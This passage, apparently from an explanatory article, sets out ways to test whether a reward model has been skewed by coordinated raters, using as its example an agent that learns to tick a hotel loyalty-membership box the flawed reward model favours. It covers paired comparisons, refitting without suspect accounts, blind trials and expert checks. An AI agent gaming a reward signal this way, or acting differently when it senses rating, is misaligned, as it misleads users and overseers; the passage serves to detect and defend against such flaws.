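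Comparing pairs that differ in only one respect is a more precise test. The developer could take 100 good hotel trajectories, copy each one but have the agent also tick the box, and score both versions with the reward model. A sound model should score nearly all the originals higher than their copies. Hahm and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 pairs, and their flawed reward model scored the version containing "AI" higher 77% of the time. The developer has to suspect a problem before testing for it, so reports from careful raters are useful for deciding what to test.

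If the reward model fails, the developer can refit it several times, leaving out a different group of accounts each time. Suppose it scores ticked boxes higher only when the data includes 40 accounts that share a funder. Those accounts are worth investigating, though they may belong to honest people who like loyalty schemes. Refitting a reward model usually takes much less computation than training the agent again.

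The most direct check is to train one agent on the market's ratings and another without them, then compare their work in a small blind trial like the one suggested earlier for Dojo's ratings. Software can also count known problems, such as new memberships, in both agents' work. If one agent ticks the box in 2% of attempts and the other in 5%, about 300 attempts by each would make the difference twice its standard error. The trial should include some tasks that give the agents no sign that their work will be rated.

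During the trial, the developer should also have experts judge the agent at several points, because the reward model's score can keep rising after the agent has stopped improving. It helps to decide beforehand which results would stop the full training run. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user test results looked good.
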